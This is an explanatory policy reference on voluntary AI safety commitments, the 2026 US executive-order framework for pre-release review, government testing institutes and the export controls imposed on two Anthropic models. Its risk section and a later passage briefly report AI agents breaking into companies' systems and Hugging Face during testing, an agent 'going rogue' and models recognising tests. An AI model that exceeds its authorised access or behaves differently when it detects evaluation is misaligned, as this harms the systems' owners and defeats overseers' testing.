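# Voluntary safety review of advanced AI models and the responsibility it leaves with a few developers

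## What are voluntary safety commitments, and who has made them?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will test, secure or release its AI models, which no law requires it to make or keep. Since 2023, most of the leading AI companies have made several such promises, some to the US and British governments and some to the public. Several have also agreed to let government scientists test new models before release. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these commitments into law, but in the United States much of AI safety still depends on promises and agreed tests, while inspection is compulsory for cars, aircraft and food.

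The commitments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced capabilities of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering science questions and operating a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art, so a model stops counting as frontier as newer models surpass it. Laws often use the amount of computation used in training instead, because a developer can calculate that before anyone knows what the model can do.

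Very few companies develop frontier models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, identifies three clear leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. One reason there are so few is cost. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

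### Why the risks are a public matter

Cyberattack is the severe risk with the most evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had gone rogue, as Sandle reported for Reuters.

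During 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests had not ruled out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting and handling the materials would still hinder that novice.

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. The July break-ins don't meet the definition either, though they make loss of control less hypothetical. The same survey also found that models more often distinguish a test from real use. This is a problem for every arrangement that relies on testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently after release.

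The safety of these models is a public matter because most of the people at risk did not choose to use them. A bank can decide whether to trust a model with its accounts, but a patient whose hospital loses its network to an AI-assisted attack had no say in the model's release. The company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell is also competing with rivals to sell it, which Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest.

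Governments may still have had reason not to legislate at once. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Voluntary promises seemed to offer a way to handle this dilemma. Several people told Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the promises were a good first step because they came faster than legislation, were more flexible, and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

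### Commitment, framework, review, audit, licence

Five terms run together in public debate, and the differences between them decide who has the last word on a release.

- A voluntary commitment is the promise itself, for example to let outside experts attack a model before the public gets it.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy, stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer writes it and can rewrite it.
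- A pre-release review is an examination of a model by a government or outside body before release. The reviewer reports what it found, and the developer still decides.
- An audit is a systematic check of a company's claims or practices, in which the auditor verifies particular statements, measures practice against a standard, or does both. One variety, the compliance audit, asks only whether a company followed its own policy. A company with a lax policy and a dangerous model can pass it.
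- A licence is permission. Releasing a model without one is unlawful, and the authority that grants it can refuse.

### The promises made since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden administration. The wording, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), comes down to this:

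1. Red-team new models, meaning have people inside and outside the company attack them to find dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons, hacking and self-replication.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders. A thief who copies the weights has the model.
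4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Give people a way to tell AI-generated sound and images from real ones.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on harms to society such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The eight commitments vary in how specific they are. A security inspector could check the promise about model weights, but the one about society's great problems is so broad that a company would find it hard to break. Even the concrete commitments are open to interpretation. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that a reward scheme excluding many kinds of model flaw would arguably still comply. None of the eight commits a company to holding back a model that does badly in testing.

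The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier in July 2023, which excluded GPT-4 and every other product then on sale. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House changed the threshold for the September group to each company's own most advanced model. The change mattered for companies some way behind the leaders, because their next model would probably surpass their last one even if it never surpassed GPT-4.

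These promises carry no penalty for a signatory that breaks them, and the White House set up no mechanism to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, and on average found public evidence for about half of what each had promised. The Biden administration called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in a fact sheet preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* it committed to pursuing bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

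In the next round, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists all seven original White House signatories, along with companies from other countries such as Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

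Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would regard as intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. This is a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 list. But the company sets the thresholds itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed them. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but did not say who would assess it. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the process. A company that changes its approach owes the public an explanation, but the section on accountability concerns internal roles and resources, so a company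 that breaks its commitments answers to its own managers and otherwise risks public embarrassment.

The resulting safety frameworks are promises to the public in general rather than to any particular party. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Typically, a company commits to adding certain protections before going further if tests show that a model has some dangerous capability. Critics can hold the company to the current text, but the company can amend it.

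Testing agreements differ from all of these because they give government scientists access to the model. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memorandums were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

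In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is valuable because a tester whose requests are all refused learns how well the safeguards held in that test, but little about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. NIST did not claim any power to delay or stop a release when it announced the agreements.

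Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let it examine models before release, also under voluntary agreements. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* provides for "priority technical access" and runs for 36 months. This memorandum, the government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI Opportunities* and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI Opportunities* are all expressly not legally binding.

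Safety testing has been useful even without legal force. By December 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and got past the safeguards of every one, though doing so took 40 times longer than two years before, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, which drew interest from other governments, according to Reuters's *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Brundage and colleagues credit the American and British institutes with finding safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. The testing's weakness is that it depends on developers' cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a British regulator that could compel access and set conditions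 for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The most recent American arrangement dates from 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. In return, the government would protect the developers' secrets. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials had settled the details by 3 August. More than a month later, the White House had yet to publish them, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

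A developer that stays out formally breaks no rule, because the order's section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence. Nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. Whether a company could comfortably refuse is disputed. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use, and the Center for American Progress argues that the United States now has de facto licensing.

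### What would count as assurance

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow a single approach across countries with different laws. They also warn that a public pledge can give the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing. To tell whether these commitments have led to real changes, an outsider needs to know what they are supposed to achieve.

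Assurance is justified confidence that a model's risk is below a stated level, based on evidence that someone other than the developer can check. A developer may be right that its model is safe and have excellent grounds for thinking so, but the public still has no assurance if no one outside the company can check those grounds.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take the company's word. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At the second level, auditors have deeper access and assess the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal they propose for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out that the company was deceiving it about something important.

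That scale suits audits, and most of what companies have agreed to is not an audit. The yardstick used from here on is this reference's own, though its questions about independence and access owe a good deal to Brundage and colleagues. It consists of five tests:

1. Is there a stated standard, clear enough that a model could fail it?
2. Is the assessor independent of the developer?
3. Does the assessor have enough access to find what it is looking for?
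4. Can anyone besides the developer act on a bad result?
5. Does the arrangement outlast a change of mind at the company, or a change of government?

The last two tests are defined in a way that favours law to some extent. But a statute can easily fail the other three, for example by requiring a company to file a report against no particular standard with an office that has no access to the model. An arrangement passes the last test, durability, if no single company or administration can abandon it when it becomes inconvenient. The standards themselves can still change, and they should as this young science develops.

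In an invented example of how the tests work, a company called Larkfield is about to release a model called Heron. Larkfield has promised in its safety framework not to release any model that gives "significant help" to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. It runs a trial in which 30 volunteers with no training in biology try to plan a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty. Six of the 15 volunteers who use Heron succeed, compared with two of the 15 who use only a search engine.

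Larkfield never set a number for what counts as significant help. After some discussion, its managers decide that this result doesn't qualify, because the released version will refuse most dangerous questions. Larkfield nominally has a standard, but Heron could hardly have failed it. If Larkfield had written beforehand that a doubling of the success rate was too much, Heron would have failed on the same trial result.

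Larkfield also hires a testing firm, Coldbrook, which gets ten days with the finished product. Coldbrook's staff are honest and skilled, but their independence is doubtful because Larkfield pays them and will choose next year's tester. They also have poor access, since they see Heron only with its safeguards on. A government institute is more independent, because Larkfield doesn't pay it, and has better access, because it receives a version without safeguards. But Larkfield has not given the institute the results of the volunteer trial, and the institute will see the next model only if Larkfield agrees.

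On a Friday, the institute reports that it is worried about Heron, which is due to launch on Monday. Larkfield's chief executive reads the report, adds a filter and launches on time, and nobody else has the power to intervene. The following spring, a rival releases a stronger model, Larkfield removes the sentence about biological weapons from its framework, and a new minister moves the institute's staff to other work.

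Nothing in the story shows that Heron is unsafe, and the filter may have been what it needed, but Larkfield's customers and neighbours have no way of knowing. It is also hard to fix this arrangement one part at a time. If parliament had given the institute power to delay the launch by a month, the institute and the company would have spent that month arguing about what "significant" means, because Larkfield's framework doesn't define it with a number.

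## How does the US government's voluntary review of new models work?

The US government's review of new AI models is based on two documents. The first, Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is public and has fewer than 400 words. The other is a seven-page framework that officials finished at the end of July and have refused to publish. The order outlines the procedure, and most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from leaks and a lawsuit.

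### What the order sets up

Trump gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and a framework through which developers could submit new models before release. The text published by the White House requires officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a piece of software, used to score different models. Trump left the tasks, the scoring and the threshold to officials, who share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

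Only hacking counts. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but was a mediocre hacker, would fall outside the order.

The determination belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. The order names nobody else for either job, so the NSA director probably does both. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called this choice significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial AI.

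The framework lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't define a trusted partner any further, though in an earlier section Trump said that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get access to covered models.

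Developers don't have to ask the government whether a model meets the threshold, but the threshold is secret, so they can't check for themselves. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, Latham & Watkins therefore told companies whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect to have to talk to the government.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give agencies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department interpreted those powers to include export controls on Anthropic's models.

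### One model's path through the steps

Suppose a developer called Tamarack is finishing a model, Juniper, that is better at breaking into software than any of the company's earlier models. Tamarack wants to give Juniper to a few partners on 3 March 2027 and to the public on 14 April.

- **4 January:** Tamarack asks the government whether Juniper is covered.
- **18 January:** After officials run the classified benchmarks, the NSA director decides that it is. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so the two weeks are a guess.
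- **1 February:** Government access begins, 30 days before the planned partner release. While officials test Juniper, they and Tamarack agree on the partners: two banks, a power company and a maker of network equipment.
- **3 March:** The partners get Juniper and start looking for holes in their own systems.
- **14 April:** Tamarack releases Juniper to everyone.

The government has had Juniper for 72 days by the time the public gets it. Press accounts often shorten the rule to "30 days before release", which doesn't make clear which release is meant. If officials counted back 30 days from the public release instead, their access would begin on 15 March, twelve days after the banks got the model.

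But the 72 days depend on Tamarack's goodwill. The order sets no minimum for either stage, so Tamarack could offer the government three days, or release the model publicly the morning after the partner release. If it skipped the partner release, the order would give no date to count back from.

The order also has no procedure for handling a model that officials find too dangerous. If they decided on 20 February that Juniper was too dangerous, they could tell Tamarack, but under the order Tamarack could still go ahead on 3 March. The threshold only determines which models the government gets to look at, and the order sets no standard that a model must pass.

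This omission is odd for a safety review, but it makes more sense if the main purpose is to give defenders a head start. A bank that gets Juniper six weeks before criminals do can use it to find and patch flaws in its own systems. To make that possible, the government has to know that a strong model is coming and who should get it first, but it can do this without reaching a verdict on the model.

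### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May at an event with technology executives, but it was called off hours beforehand, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The draft he declined to sign, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is almost word for word the order he signed twelve days later. The only substantive change in section 3 shortened the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Both versions count the access period back from the model's release to other trusted partners and include the disclaimer about licensing.

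David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had reportedly taken the industry's objections to him the night before. According to Gizmodo, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary process might eventually become mandatory. Trump similarly told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

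A source for Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window and with securing a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. The May draft had no mandate for Sacks to remove, so it seems more likely that he stopped someone from adding one. Some of Trump's allies wanted greater government oversight of frontier models. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had called for it and urged Trump to sign.

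The best-supported argument for a voluntary design is that developers were already cooperating. They were giving CAISI models to test, although it had no power to demand them. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google announced on 21 July, before officials had finished the framework, that the government had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That may be enough motivation for a firm with federal contracts and lobbyists in Washington, but the government has little leverage over a firm that stops caring about its approval.

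The argument about speed is also reasonable. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the lawsuit over the framework, says leading developers had been releasing new models every few weeks or months. At that pace, after a 90-day wait, partners might receive a model that a rival had already surpassed. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the signed order as a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security (quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*). But the shorter window gives officials two months less to test a model and warn people about what it can do.

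Sacks's worry that a voluntary review would become compulsory outlasted the 60 days. Ropes & Gray made much the same point about the order Trump signed, saying that once the government has review windows and a list of trusted partners, companies may come to treat taking part as a requirement.

### What is known of the unpublished framework

On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but gave no details about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the document with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited learned about it from the press.

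The fullest account of the terms is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which draws on several people briefed on the meetings. In their telling:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework.
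- During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its employees' access and logs who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration do the reviewing.
- Companies should send in versions as close to release as possible.

The definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which covers models based on their scores on secret hacking tests. "National security risks" might include biological weapons as well, or it might just be a loose description of the same tests. People at the companies didn't seem to know which it meant. One of them told Axios in September that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean". Researchers at IAPS, a policy institute, had identified this as a consequential gap when Trump signed the order. Officials don't seem to have filled it, at least not in the document they showed to companies.

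The most surprising term is the exclusion of open models. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Defenders of the exclusion point out that the framework depends on cooperation, and that the open models Washington worries about most are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, speaking to Axios for *AI+ Government* (2026), called the framework a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never going to be the right tool for models from Moonshot or Alibaba. This explains why the framework can't reach Chinese developers, but not why it excludes open models from American ones. Officials have told companies that the framework may cover open models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

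It is unclear whether the exclusion helps open developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that some people think it will help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, while others fear customers will come to prefer closed models because they look "government-approved".

Companies use their own models for months before anyone outside sees them, and Nolan notes that earlier proposals for overseeing AI often missed this. The limits on employee access address this internal use, but if a developer submits a nearly finished version, most of it has already happened. A review shortly before launch can come too late to prevent accidents like the one in July, when OpenAI agents, including an unreleased model, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing.

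Even the companies taking part don't have a copy of the final text. Officials had circulated a draft for comment, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that they didn't let anyone scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. The companies were relying largely on memory and still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models.

### The dispute over secrecy

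Trump's order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process, but not the framework. When reporters asked for the framework, an official told Axios that just because something was unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Defenders of the secrecy gave Mitchell two reasons, national security and the evolving nature of the document. The national security argument is convincing for the benchmarks. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which kinds of attack the NSA was worried about. Officials also have some reason not to publish rules they expect to rewrite as models change, since companies might make plans around terms that don't last.

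Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted the case for secret benchmarks but told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Critics of very different politics agree. On 4 August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced a letter from her and four other Democratic senators in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, with a classified annex if needed. The senators argued that clear standards would help national security by preserving companies' incentive to build trusted American models. In September, a coalition that broadly supported the administration's work on AI also asked Trump to release the framework,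 in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. It asked only for the text, terms, participants and legal basis, not for the benchmarks or the threshold. It argued that a company left off the list of trusted partners can't find out why, and that the public can't tell whether officials chose the partners on merit or as a favour.

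In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The two sides also reached an agreement that month about producing documents. But in November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined on 30 October to produce the key documents.

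When the government refused to release its records on the review, it had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. One record is the framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its only record on the legal authority for the review. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

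Those messages begin on 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they had finished the framework. The government says it is withholding the partners' names because it derived them from confidential customer lists. This suggests that a developer proposes its own customers and officials clear them. If so, a rural hospital that isn't already a customer may have no way to become a partner. Withholding the names is defensible because they are commercially sensitive and would show a thief who wanted an unreleased model whom to attack. These reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, since publishing them wouldn't identify anybody.

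The government also claimed that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied partly on an exemption that covers only properly classified records. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless somebody classified the document afterwards. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### Where CAISI's agreements fit in

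CAISI doesn't appear in the order, and its parent body, NIST, has only a minor role. In the May draft the departments had to consult NIST's director, and in the signed order they consult the commerce secretary through the director.

CAISI's agreements with developers are separate from the framework and predate it. According to NIST, they cover both testing and joint research. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A model doesn't have to reach a threshold before CAISI can test it, and the agreements concern national security in general. So if any part of the government examines a model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking, it will probably be CAISI.

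The administration hasn't explained how the two arrangements fit together. CAISI's staff may help carry out the 30-day reviews, or a developer may have to submit the same model twice. It's also unclear whether giving CAISI a model satisfies the framework.

In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If so, the public has lost a source of government findings that didn't depend on the developers' own accounts.

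### How the design does on the five tests

The order does include a standard, but only for deciding which models qualify for review. A score fixed in advance would improve on Larkfield's undefined "significant help", even if the score was secret, though outsiders can't tell whether the NSA fixed the score in advance or applies the same one to every company. Trump didn't ask officials to decide how dangerous a covered model would have to be to justify withholding it.

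The arrangement is more independent, because developers don't pay the NSA and can't replace it with a friendlier agency. But the NSA is not a neutral assessor. It would have to catch its own mistake if it set the threshold too high, and it has a professional interest in hacking. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that agencies are to assess how models might be used in offensive as well as defensive operations. An agency that wants to use a model's skills may not be the best judge of whether the developer should reduce them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

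The government could get excellent access to new models. Few commercial testers know as much about hacking as the NSA does, and 30 days with a nearly finished model is three times as long as Coldbrook had with Heron. But the order doesn't guarantee any of this, and it leaves open whether officials get the model with its safeguards off and whether they see the developer's own test results. The framework may settle both points, but only people who have been shown it would know whether it does.

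The voluntary review is not very durable. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, a developer can stop taking part, and officials can rewrite an unpublished framework without the public knowing.

The order also gives nobody the power to act on a bad result. Officials may have some informal leverage, because a developer that wants their help choosing partners has a reason to listen to them. But Tamarack still decides whether to release Juniper, and its managers would also remember what happened to Anthropic in June.

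## Is the review voluntary in practice, and what law does it rest on?

No law obliges a developer to take part in the review that Trump set up on 2 June 2026. Within four weeks, though, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI, with only a request, to hold back a third. Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to do either, so they used export-control law against Anthropic. Nobody had used that law on access to an AI model before.

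### From the export controls to the release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They have the same underlying abilities, but Fable was released to the general public with extra safeguards, including some against hacking, while Mythos went only to selected organisations. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. By this account, the US government had helped test Fable shortly before it ordered access suspended.

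At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to act, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

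The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, for Fable, according to a later Anthropic statement reported by MLex (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which is some reason to think the warning was sincere. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the problem was. David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair it, that this had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

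More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). But an official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own defences, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats. That reason for the ban has little to do with one jailbreak and would apply equally to any rival's model of similar strength.

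On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place, but *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

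OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said that the government had asked for the limited preview and knew who the partners were. The company also wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer networks, among others.

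Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable began to return on 1 July. By then Anthropic had promised to give the government its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It had also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

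### What the law was written for

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which civilian goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Iranian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Iran.

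Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

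Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. A private letter makes sense in those cases because a public rule would take months and the shipment might leave within a week. Lutnick's letter was much broader than these because it applied to every foreign national rather than to particular customers.

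The law is an awkward fit in several places, starting with what the controlled item is. Rozenshtein points out that a model's weights are the easiest thing to call technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on them alone would have applied only to the company's foreign staff, some of whom the company might need to fix the flaw. A Commerce rule written under Biden put model weights on the control list and might have helped, but the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

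Another question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A paralegal in Toronto who asks Fable to summarise a contract receives a summary, but not the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The members who voted for it presumably thought BIS did not already have that power.

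The government has an answer, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. Access to a model may amount to releasing its technology if it lets a rival copy that technology. Someone who puts enough questions to a model can train another model on the replies, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters this argument with a close parallel in the existing rules. A determined engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein suggests instead that dangerous answers from the model would themselves be controlled technology. This argument is cleverer, but Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

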